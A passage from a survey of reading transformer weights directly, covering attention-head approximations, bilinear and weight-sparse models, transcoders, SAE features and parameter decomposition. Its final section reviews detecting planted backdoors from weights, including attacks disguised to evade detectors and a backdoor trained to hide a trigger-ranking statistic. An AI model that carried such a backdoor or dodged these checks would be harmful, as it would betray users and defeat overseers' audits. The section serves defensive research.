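where pᵢ depends on the position, c(xᵢ) depends on the token there, and the sum runs over all positions so far. Replacing the real attention patterns with this approximation typically moved about 5% of the attention to other positions.

Suppose c is 2 for function words such as "the" and 1 for all other words, and half the words in a text are function words. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 500 randomly chosen words, the denominator will nearly always be between 1.45 and 1.55. If it splits its attention evenly between only two words, the denominator could be 1, 1.5 or 2. The denominator is therefore most predictable for heads that spread their attention widely and don't distinguish much between tokens.

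Gibson used six heads of this kind and calculated one denominator for each from a calibration text with a typical share of function words, with "the" as the current token and the position fixed halfway through the model's maximum context. Everything else came from the weights. Multiplying each head's OV product by a neuron's input weights gives the contribution of every token in the vocabulary, so the heads' combined effect on the neuron becomes a weighted count of the words in the text.

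This let Gibson search for neurons that respond to the general context. He ranked neurons by their twentieth-largest token contribution, so that one or two extreme tokens couldn't give a neuron a high rank, and found hundreds with readable token lists. Neuron 704 responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. Tokens such as "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Melbourne" push its activation up, while tokens such as "favor", "center" and "Texas" push it down. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or code.

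Gibson found neuron 704 even though it was not active on the calibration text, which only had to give reasonable denominators. An SAE or a search for strongly activating passages would have found it only if the data included Commonwealth English. Someone without the training data could probably write a suitable calibration text.

Gibson then ran the model on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText and compared the predicted contributions with the real ones. The median correlation across the selected neurons was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. This is good evidence that the method predicts what the six heads send to a neuron, but weaker evidence about when the neuron is active, because that also depends on the current token and the other six heads.

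The method is less accurate on texts with an unusual share of function words. In the made-up example, code with only 10% function words would have a denominator of 1.1, so using 1.5 would make every contribution about 27% too small. On the Bible, the method consistently underestimated the input to a neuron for religious text. Gibson suggests using a calibration text from the same domain, which requires some idea of the domain. He also used 1,000 texts to check that the denominators were stable, far more data than the method itself requires.

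This method may be difficult to extend to other models. It covers only the first layer, and many newer models encode position by rotating the queries and keys. In such a model, a head could attend more to one token than to another at some distances and less at others. Gibson looked briefly at Pythia models, which use rotation, and couldn't rule this out.

### Why heads are easier to read than MLP features

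Once the softmax has set a head's attention weights, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, so a product of matrices describes it exactly. An MLP can't be described this way because each neuron applies a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers can still multiply matrices to find what feeds into a first-layer neuron, as Gibson did, and how a last-layer neuron affects the logits. Linking one MLP to the next is much harder.

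Heads are also ready-made units, and there are few of them. Each of Kundu's models has 24 heads, which form only 216 pairs across different layers, so computing every composition score is easy. Each model also has 6,144 neurons, and finding better units than neurons usually requires learning a dictionary from activations.

Copying and matching can also be detected without knowing what the tokens mean. Rotating the whole stream would not change the eigenvalues of W_O W_V, which show whether a head writes back the directions it reads. This is why Claude could find induction heads after Kundu had removed the embeddings. There is no comparable test for an MLP feature that responds to Arabic script, because only its connection to particular tokens makes it an Arabic feature.

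The same reasoning suggests that heads with less regular behavior will be harder to read. A head that attends to different things in news and in code has no simple eigenvalue pattern, and its tables are subject to the skip-trigram problem that arises when tokens compete for attention. Heads also contain fewer than half of the parameters in most transformers. About two thirds of the parameters in Kundu's models are in the MLPs, and a list of induction and previous-token heads explains none of those.

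## Changing the model or the units so that weights can be read

MLPs are harder to read than attention heads because their neurons are nonlinear and often respond to several unrelated things. Some researchers train models whose weights are easier to read, while others look for better units than neurons in an ordinary model. Almost all of these methods need data at some stage, even when the last step uses only the weights.

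### Replacing the ReLU with a product

In a bilinear MLP, each neuron multiplies two readings of the input instead of applying a ReLU to one. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this change to read a whole layer from its weights. If x is the input and w and v are a neuron's two rows of weights, its activation is

(w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

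The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs. An output matrix combines the neurons, as in an ordinary MLP, so the layer's effect on any output direction is given by a weighted sum of the neurons' matrices. This sum, Q, describes the effect exactly for every input.

Entries (i, j) and (j, i) of Q both multiply xᵢxⱼ, so replacing each with their average changes nothing. This makes Q symmetric, which guarantees real eigenvalues λₖ and perpendicular eigenvectors uₖ. The output is then

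xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ (uₖ·x)²

Each eigenvector contributes separately, so a researcher can study one at a time.

For a case with two inputs, let x₁ be 1 when the current word is a negation such as "not", and let x₂ be 1 when the model would otherwise predict a negative word such as "bad". A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes x₁x₂. Its matrix is [0 1; 0 0], which becomes [0 0.5; 0.5 0] after averaging. The eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.5, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −0.5:

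| Input | Positive term, ¼(x₁ + x₂)² | Negative term, −¼(x₁ − x₂)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation only (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Negative word only (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Both (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The terms cancel unless both inputs are present, so a pair of eigenvalues with similar sizes and opposite signs can indicate an AND. Because the terms are squared, reversing the sign of both inputs doesn't change the output, so (−1, −1) also gives 1.

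Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a six-layer transformer with about 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. One SAE feature in layer 4 is active on words such as "not" and "never", and raises the logits of "good", "safe" and "nice". Two eigenvalues of its matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Features that promote negative words interact strongly with features for negation, and neither group has much effect alone. The two eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 on tokens where it is active.

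They describe this circuit as cherry-picked, but also tested many other SAE features in this model and two larger ones. On tokens where a feature was active, its top eigenvector alone gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. The strong activations of a typical feature therefore depend on only a few directions in the layer's input.

Calculating the eigenvectors requires no forward pass, but the researcher first has to choose an output direction. In a shallow model, the rows of the unembedding can supply one for each token. In the deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took both the output directions and the input features from SAEs, which they trained on about 150 million tokens for the TinyStories model. The weights therefore show how the MLP computes a feature, but finding the features required running the model on text.

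The correlation depends heavily on the quality of the SAE. In a model with 335 million parameters, training the SAE for 16 times as long raised the average correlation obtained with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAE features keep changing after reconstruction has levelled off. A researcher could use this correlation to check an SAE, because it can reveal a difference that barely changes the reconstruction error, the usual score.

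Another version, which needs no output directions, reshapes all the pairwise weights into one large matrix and applies SVD. Pearce and colleagues demonstrated it only on a classifier of handwritten digits. The strongest output direction it found roughly separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from 5, which has a horizontal one.

The best results they got without running the model also come from digit classifiers. The eigenvectors of a classifier trained without added noise were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. From these weights alone, they built patterns that made the classifier give wrong answers. This is good evidence that the eigenvectors matter to the model's behavior. But an eigenvector of an image model can be drawn as a picture, whereas the residual stream of a language model has no such natural display.

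Bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly. On TinyStories, a bilinear transformer reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for one with SwiGLU, the gated activation function in many current models, after the same number of passes through the data. Given the same training time, the losses were almost equal. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters to bilinear layers by gradually removing its activation function during fine-tuning. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy they fine-tuned normally.

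The eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be readable, because they must be perpendicular and so can mix features in superposition, as singular vectors can. The method also analyzes only one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, and in the TinyStories model a full table of these would have 512⁴ (about 69 billion) entries for each output direction.

### Training with mostly zero weights

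In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept ordinary neurons but forced most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they zeroed all but the largest entries of each matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. The models learned to predict Python code. Most have eight layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, a much larger architecture than those of the small transformers compared here, but in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

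Sparsity makes single weights more meaningful. Rotating the residual stream of a sparse model would fill in the zeros in its weights, a constraint that dense models don't have, so training favors putting a concept on one particular channel. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the method's big advantage is certainty that the connections are sparse and free of interference weights. A remaining weight can still serve several purposes, though, and the paper acknowledges that concepts are often spread over a few neurons or channels that also do other jobs.

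To measure how readable the models are, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at or below a target, by learning which neurons and channels could be frozen at their average activation. They then counted the nonzero weights, or edges, between the remaining parts. At any given task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from a dense model with the same loss on its training distribution.

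The circuit for closing strings has only nine edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the head therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

All of this depends on data, since the search runs the model on examples of one task. Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to trace such circuits by following edges, without examples. To judge how realistic this is, they counted how many edges connect each circuit's main parts to the rest of the model:

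| Circuit | Edges to the rest of the model | Could someone trace it without task data? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | They are optimistic |
| Tracking whether a variable is a set or a string | 100 | It may be difficult |
| Counting how deeply a list is nested | 283, plus 1,217 from parts that the simplified account omits | It would probably be difficult |

They chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's work.

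The list-counting circuit gives the best evidence that the researchers understood the model, because their description of it predicted errors on new inputs. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake on long lists.

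Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study existing dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. In what they call preliminary results, changing the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type strongly shifted the dense model's prediction, while an edit for a different task had a weaker effect.

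### Small circuits that differ from the model

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on SimpleStories, a collection of stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense model. These circuits looked interpretable, but they didn't always do what the full model did.

In one test, Drori gave the search a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. A circuit of about 30 nodes (neurons and channels) got more than 95% of the examples right, although there was no reason for the model to learn this rule. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

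Pruning can create an ability that the full model lacks. Suppose one part of the model adds 4 to the logit of "when" after a female name and another part subtracts 4. The full model has no preference for "when", but removing the second part leaves a circuit that appears to solve the task. A large network has many such combinations, and the search selects for those that lower the task loss.

Drori also found that some components behaved differently after pruning. When choosing a pronoun, one head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The pruned head still succeeded because the remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Other nodes changed meaning, including one that separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

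The clearest failure involved prompts with two names, where the pronoun had to match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. That rule always fails when both names have the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, while the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

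These results apply to the search for circuits, and Drori explicitly doesn't conclude that sparse training is a bad idea. Drori also set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing only the circuit badly damaged performance. This shows that the circuit matters to the model, but it could still behave differently by itself. Until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search, the figure of 16 is better evidence about circuits that can do a task than about those the model uses.

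### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without searching for circuits. They set a single nonzero MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change on ordinary text. A language model then reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. For example, a function might return true whenever the current token is a number.

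To score a function, they first remove the weight everywhere and measure the rise in loss, which Turner and colleagues call helpfulness, here for an actual parameter instead of a virtual weight. They then restore the weight only where the function returns true and measure the share of the rise this reverses, which they call recovery. The inverse is the share reversed by restoring the weight everywhere else instead.

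Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only on numbers leaves the loss 0.0001 above normal, while restoring it on everything except numbers leaves the loss 0.0009 above normal. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, so it is 0.9 here. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and returns true on at most half of all tokens. The second condition excludes functions that succeed only because they cover almost everything.

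The functions could still describe accidents of the text that produced them, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored them again on text that the language model hadn't seen. Their strictest measure uses ten separate samples and requires the average score to clear the threshold reliably:

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
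| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These are shares of all the sampled nonzero weights, most of which barely affect the loss. Among weights with a large effect, 20% to 30% in the sparse models had an explanation that worked on new text, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. The abstract reports 12% to 31% for sparse models, but that range matches no column in the results table, so the figures above are safer to use.

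The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Gao and colleagues' model works on Python code, and its higher rate may partly reflect the regularity of code. The choice of language model changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

A single entry in a dense matrix is seldom a natural unit, and this test confirms that it is a poor one, so the low rates for dense models don't mean that nobody can explain them. In sparse models, single weights can even give more detail than a neuron. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers, and separate input weights handle numbers with one, two or three digits.

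Some weights are harder to explain because they depend on context. One weight in the string-closing circuit reduces the model's tendency to close a string too early. The best score for this weight was −0.98 when functions could read only the current token, and rose to 0.83 when they could also read up to eight earlier tokens. A rule that needs more context than that would probably fail the test, even if it is simple to describe.

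Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that their functions show when a weight matters, not what it computes. The experiment shows that many weights in sparse models have a role that people can describe, but because every step uses text, it doesn't show that anyone could discover that role from the weights alone.

### Reading transcoder features without examples

Changing the units avoids retraining the model. A researcher needs text to train a transcoder, which learns a dictionary of features, but can then read the connections between features from dot products. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that this gives more general answers than experiments on single inputs. For example, an experiment on one text might show that an early feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. The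 dot products between the later feature and all the earlier ones are the same for every text, so they can suggest answers to both questions.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried this in "blind case studies", interpreting features without looking at specific examples. A researcher can start with a list of the tokens that directly activate a feature, like the Polish surname endings described earlier. The researcher can also trace the feature back to its largest contributors, keep only the most important, and repeat this for each one.

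Tracing the circuit behind a particular activation still uses the text, even if the analyst doesn't look at it. It requires running the model on that text, because each earlier feature's contribution depends on how active the feature is, and paths through attention depend on the attention scores. Once the transcoder exists, only the dot products and the token lists can be calculated without running the model.

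Token lists also have a clear limit, since they leave out anything that reaches a feature through attention or earlier MLPs. Another experiment in the paper suggests how much this matters. Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, a larger model, using the texts that activated each one most. They didn't know which features came from which method:

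| Rating | Transcoder | SAE trained on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |
| Interpretable and apparently tied to one token, regardless of context | 6 | 16 |

The transcoder features were about as interpretable as the SAE features, but only 6 of the 41 seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. A token list could describe those six almost completely. For most of the others, it would at best include some of the tokens involved and miss the context that matters. Turner and colleagues' newline feature shows that this can happen even in a one-layer model.

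The dot products describe the transcoder exactly, but any difference between the transcoder and the real MLP is another source of error in describing the model.

### SAE features that predict tokens

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) apply similar calculations to SAEs from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, models far larger than the transformers compared here. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the embedding to find tokens that might activate the feature, and its decoder vector by the unembedding to find tokens whose logits it raises. They also calculate how the feature affects queries and keys in the next attention layer, since a feature may direct attention without matching any particular token.

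They then count the features that are clearly connected to a group of tokens. For each feature, they take the top ten tokens from one of these lists and measure how similar they are in spelling and in embedding. They also measure how strongly the scores concentrate on a few tokens. A feature counts only if it passes all three tests. On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B.

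These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one so that half of the features pass in a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, one eighth of the features would pass all three tests if the tests were independent, and half would if the tests always agreed. A figure of about 25% therefore reflects the choice of thresholds as much as the SAEs themselves. The differences between layers are more reliable, since they changed little when Liu and Deng moved the thresholds moderately.

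In both Gemma models, the share of token features was high in early and late layers and lower in between. In Llama, few early features predicted output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. The features linked to input tokens were mostly in early layers. Llama has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, while Gemma uses one matrix for both. An analyst who checked only output tokens would have missed most of the token features in Llama's early layers.

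Liu and Deng tested the output side by removing features while the models ran on text. In 88% to 100% of cases, removing a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature that had failed. So later layers don't usually cancel the effect, but the model may not benefit from it. The harmful weight that Turner and colleagues found from "IN" to "utions" also raises a logit, and their French feature had a coherent but misleading list of tokens.

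Once the SAE exists, the calculations need no text, but training the SAE and running this experiment both do. Another SAE trained on the same text might give somewhat different counts.

### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead of the activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, and the aim is for only a few of these to be needed on any one input. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list three methods of this kind from 2025, including attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition.

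A small example shows why the weights aren't enough to choose the split. The matrix W = [3 1; 1 3] can be divided by columns or by singular directions:

By columns: [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3]

By singular directions: [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

If every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the column split is simpler, because one component gives the whole output and the other gives zero, while the singular split needs both components. If the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, the singular split needs only one component for each input and the column split needs both. W is the same in both cases, so which split is simpler depends on the inputs, not on W alone.

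Attribution-based decomposition estimates how much each component affects the output on a given input and trains the components so that few have a large effect. Stochastic decomposition tests more directly whether the other components are unnecessary, by removing random selections of them. In a comment on Drori's post, one of the developers explains that removing all of them at once had been misleading, because their effects could cancel out. Their group switched to random removals, then to an adversary that searches for the most damaging ones. The adversary must make the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, since otherwise it could exploit random noise to make a correct decomposition fail the test.

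This stricter test would probably catch many of Drori's misleading circuits. In the example with contributions of 4 and −4, a random removal would sometimes leave the −4 in place, and the apparent ability would disappear.

Researchers have started to apply parameter decomposition to language models, including the four-layer model that Goodfire studied. Its advantage over an SAE is that the components add up to the model's actual weights, so it is less likely to find structure that exists only in the data. But training the components takes many runs on text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also raise the concern that a component may reflect the pressure to find a simple decomposition rather than the model's own computation, which is also a problem with SAEs.

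### Keeping the original neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues give evidence that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides, and they use neurons to trace circuits. This challenges the assumption, shared by all of this work on new units, that neurons are poor ones. If the result holds in small transformers, it would make weight-reading much simpler. A neuron's input and output weights are already part of the model, so there is no need to train a dictionary, whose features can change with the random seed.

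A sparse circuit isn't necessarily readable, because its few neurons may each respond to several unrelated things. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the effects of neurons on tokens were harder to predict than those of SAE features. Liu and Deng cite earlier work in which explaining neurons by the tokens they predict generally did worse than a baseline. The developer who commented on Drori's post suspected that selective removal might also be affecting recent work on neurons, but hadn't checked.

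Neurons are a useful baseline for any method that learns new units. An analyst without text can list the tokens that a neuron promotes in the last layer, and can do this for every neuron in a small model. If a learned dictionary gives only slightly clearer lists, the improvement may not justify needing text to train it. Bricken and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement is worthwhile for one-layer models, but an analyst without text can't train the dictionary.

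## Detecting planted backdoors from weights alone

A dictionary or probe trained on text is little help against a backdoor unless the text happens to contain the trigger, which can be a phrase that nobody would write by accident. Nobody can try every possible trigger either, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 billion billion sequences of four tokens. But the backdoor's rule is in the weights whether or not anyone finds the trigger. This makes backdoors a stronger case for weight inspection than copying heads or Arabic features, which anyone with a corpus can find, and the strongest case overall.

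### Teaching a language model to use weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra and colleagues tested backdoor detection from weights alone on very small transformers. Each has one layer, two attention heads and a residual stream of eight dimensions. It reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 and assigns them to one of ten classes. They put its size at about 2,000 parameters without the embedding table, although the dimensions they list imply only about 700. The auditor doesn't get the embedding table, which has another 8,000 parameters.

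The auditor is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. A learned linear layer turns each row of a weight matrix, which has 8 or 16 numbers, into a vector of 2,048 numbers, the width of Qwen's residual stream. A learned vector added to this one marks which matrix the row came from. Qwen processes the resulting vectors, rather than the weights as printed digits, together with a question in English. Unlike Claude in Kundu's experiments, it gets extensive training for the task.

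In the first phase, Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen to simulate the targets. They started with dot products, on which Qwen's accuracy stayed near chance (10%) for about 2,000 training steps and then jumped to 92%. Computing an entire MLP in one pass was too hard for Qwen, and its accuracy stuck at 45%. It could reach that level from the MLP's input alone, without using the weights, because the residual stream carries the input past the MLP unchanged. They therefore had Qwen compute one matrix product at a time, five per forward pass of the target, while ordinary code did the steps in between. This way, Qwen reached 99% accuracy on targets it had never seen.

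A few lines of code could calculate these products exactly, so the result shows only that a language model can learn to use weights in this form. Simulation also doesn't solve the trigger problem, because someone still has to choose the input.

### Training on harmless defects

In the second phase, Qwen answered questions about the target's weights, such as whether the target has dead neurons or whether one path through the attention dominates. Answering these questions requires no forward pass of the target. The training set had about 4,400 small models, some normal and others with a deliberate defect, such as zeroed neurons, added noise or enlarged attention matrices.

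None of these models had a backdoor, but some had learned, in addition to their normal task, that a certain token indicates a certain class wherever it appears. A one-token backdoor is much the same, except that an attacker plants it. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and describe their result as transfer from harmless shortcuts to backdoors. It's hard to tell how much transfer occurred without repeating the experiment with the shortcut models left out.

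They tested Qwen on 50 clean and 50 backdoored models, combining its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score for each. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the standard attack, the AUROC was 0.93, give or take 0.04 over five runs. On an even mixture of four attack types it was 0.81:

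| Attack | Total size of the weights | Hand-made detector for the attention path | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Disguised to match clean models on the detectors' statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Faint, and only partly effective | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Mostly bypassing the path that the detector checks | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The hand-made detector measures the value and output matrices of the attention head. It does slightly better than Qwen on the standard attack but no better than chance on the last two. Qwen's worst result is much better than the hand-made detector's, which matters to a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect.

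These figures are imprecise. If the mixed set also had 50 backdoored models, there were only about a dozen of each type, which gives an AUROC of 0.77 a standard error of about 0.08. The differences in the first two rows are therefore too small to mean much, while the larger ones in the last two are harder to attribute to chance. Scores may also vary considerably between sets of test models. In the main test of the standard attack, the best hand-made detector scored 0.75, far below the 0.93 in the table.

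Learning to simulate targets first didn't help overall. Starting the second phase from the simulator raised Kabra and colleagues' AUROC to 0.97 on the standard attack but lowered it to about 0.50 on the faint one and 0.73 on the mixed set. A simple probe on Qwen's early layers already separated clean models from backdoored ones with an AUROC of 0.88, so much of the signal may come from fairly simple weight statistics. Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a smaller detector trained on the same defects would do as well.

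### False alarms when backdoors are rare

On the standard attack, Qwen can detect 94% of backdoored models if the user accepts false alarms on 20% of clean ones. In a test set that is half backdoored, about 82% of the alarms at this setting are true. But backdoors are presumably much rarer among models that people actually download. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, screening 10,000 models gives:

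| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 94 | 6 |
| 9,900 clean models | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Only 94 of the 2,074 alarms are true, so an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 4.5%, which is far too low to justify accusing anyone. The absence of an alarm is more informative, because it lowers the probability to about 0.08%. The detector could be useful to select a fifth of the models for a slower test, though it would probably do worse against attacks other than the standard one.

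For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%. A test with 50 clean models can't establish a rate that low, because even one false alarm would give a rate of 2%.

### Classifiers trained on backdoored examples

Older weight detectors learn from models labelled as clean or backdoored. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier directly on the weights of such models. Average weight size was useless for telling the two apart in the contest data they checked, although they had expected backdoored networks to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. Judging by the "total size" column, weight size seems similarly unhelpful for Kabra and colleagues' models.

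Some of their networks are small image classifiers, which are closer in size to Kabra and colleagues' targets than most language models are. Training from random starting weights creates a problem because the same hidden unit can end up in any position. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change what the network does, but it changes the order of the weights that the backdoor detector reads. Huster and colleagues avoided this by sorting the values in each weight array, which discards their positions. On small networks for handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87.

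With sorting, a classifier trained on one kind of trigger also detected another in small networks trained on pictures of clothing, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 1.00. But this kind of transfer isn't reliable. In contests run by TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, the main version of the method scored 0.89 to 1.00 in five rounds but only 0.52 in a sixth, where the test models differed more from the training models.

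The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when similar models are available for comparison. It was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, which runs a model repeatedly to reconstruct a trigger, was arguably more successful. It produces evidence that someone can check, whereas weight analysis usually gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis and confirming suspicions with trigger inversion, which fits the base-rate calculation.

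### Adapters

Many people customise a large language model with a LoRA adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to one of the model's frozen weight matrices. An adapter is convenient to inspect because it contains only the change that fine-tuning made.

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduced each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices, including the largest singular value and how much it dominates the others. They trained their detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three model families. It correctly classified every adapter in test sets of 50 clean and 50 backdoored ones. The base models have 2 to 3 billion parameters, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector.

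A perfect score on 50 clean adapters leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of clean adapters would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on those 50. If one adapter in a hundred were backdoored, only about one in seven of that detector's alarms would be correct.

The larger problem is detecting attacks that were not in the training set. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested a five-statistic version of this detector on such attacks, and its average AUROC was 0.47. Their own detector, which summarises the singular values of each attention head separately, averaged 0.94 on the same test. In a broader test, it scored only 0.64 on one unfamiliar attack. On an unfamiliar type of adapter it scored 0.26, so it usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Pitzalis and colleagues also warn that their accuracy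 figures assume the user knows how many adapters are backdoored.

The statistic that detects backdoors can vary between collections of adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of size perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but size was one of the weakest signals in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' data. *Token-Level Generalization* also tested a detector that runs each adapter on a set of prompts, but the detector's success depends on including prompts close to the unknown trigger.

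### Recovering part of the trigger

None of these weight detectors identifies the trigger. Kabra and colleagues withheld the embedding table that connects vectors to tokens, so Qwen couldn't have identified the trigger in their experiment. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of the trigger by comparing a suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from.

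Let ΔW be the change in a weight matrix and xₖ the vector that token k typically brings to that matrix. The length of ΔW xₖ measures how strongly the change affects the token. This measure is almost useless by itself, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens every time. Khilar therefore subtracts the average for clean fine-tuned models and divides by their standard deviation:

z(k) = (‖ΔW xₖ‖ − μₖ) / sₖ

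Suppose one token has a length of 9 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1. Its z is 0.5. Another token has a length of 3, but clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 10. The second token is much more suspicious, although its raw length is smaller.

For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. The models were SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, both far larger than the small transformers compared here. The method never runs the suspect model, but it runs the trusted base model to measure xₖ and needs several clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

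The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep this statistic low, the method no longer ranked a trigger token first in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The signal also isn't what makes the backdoor work, since restoring all the inspected weights to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time.

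Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of them. Kabra and colleagues cite work on backdoors whose triggers no efficient method can find by running the model. These proofs assume the attacker designs the weights, so they may not apply to backdoors created by ordinary training on poisoned examples.

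### Comparison with activation-based detectors

Nobody seems to have tested an activation-based detector on transformers as small as Kabra and colleagues' targets. The nearest comparison uses SmolLM2-360M, one of the models in Khilar's study. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, ran the original model and a backdoored version on the same texts, then trained an SAE on the differences between their activations. The best feature was active only on texts containing the trigger, but it was active on just 25% of those texts.

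We can learn little about the SAE from the 25% figure, because the scoring rule allows no higher score. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 texts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could count as active on only a quarter of them.

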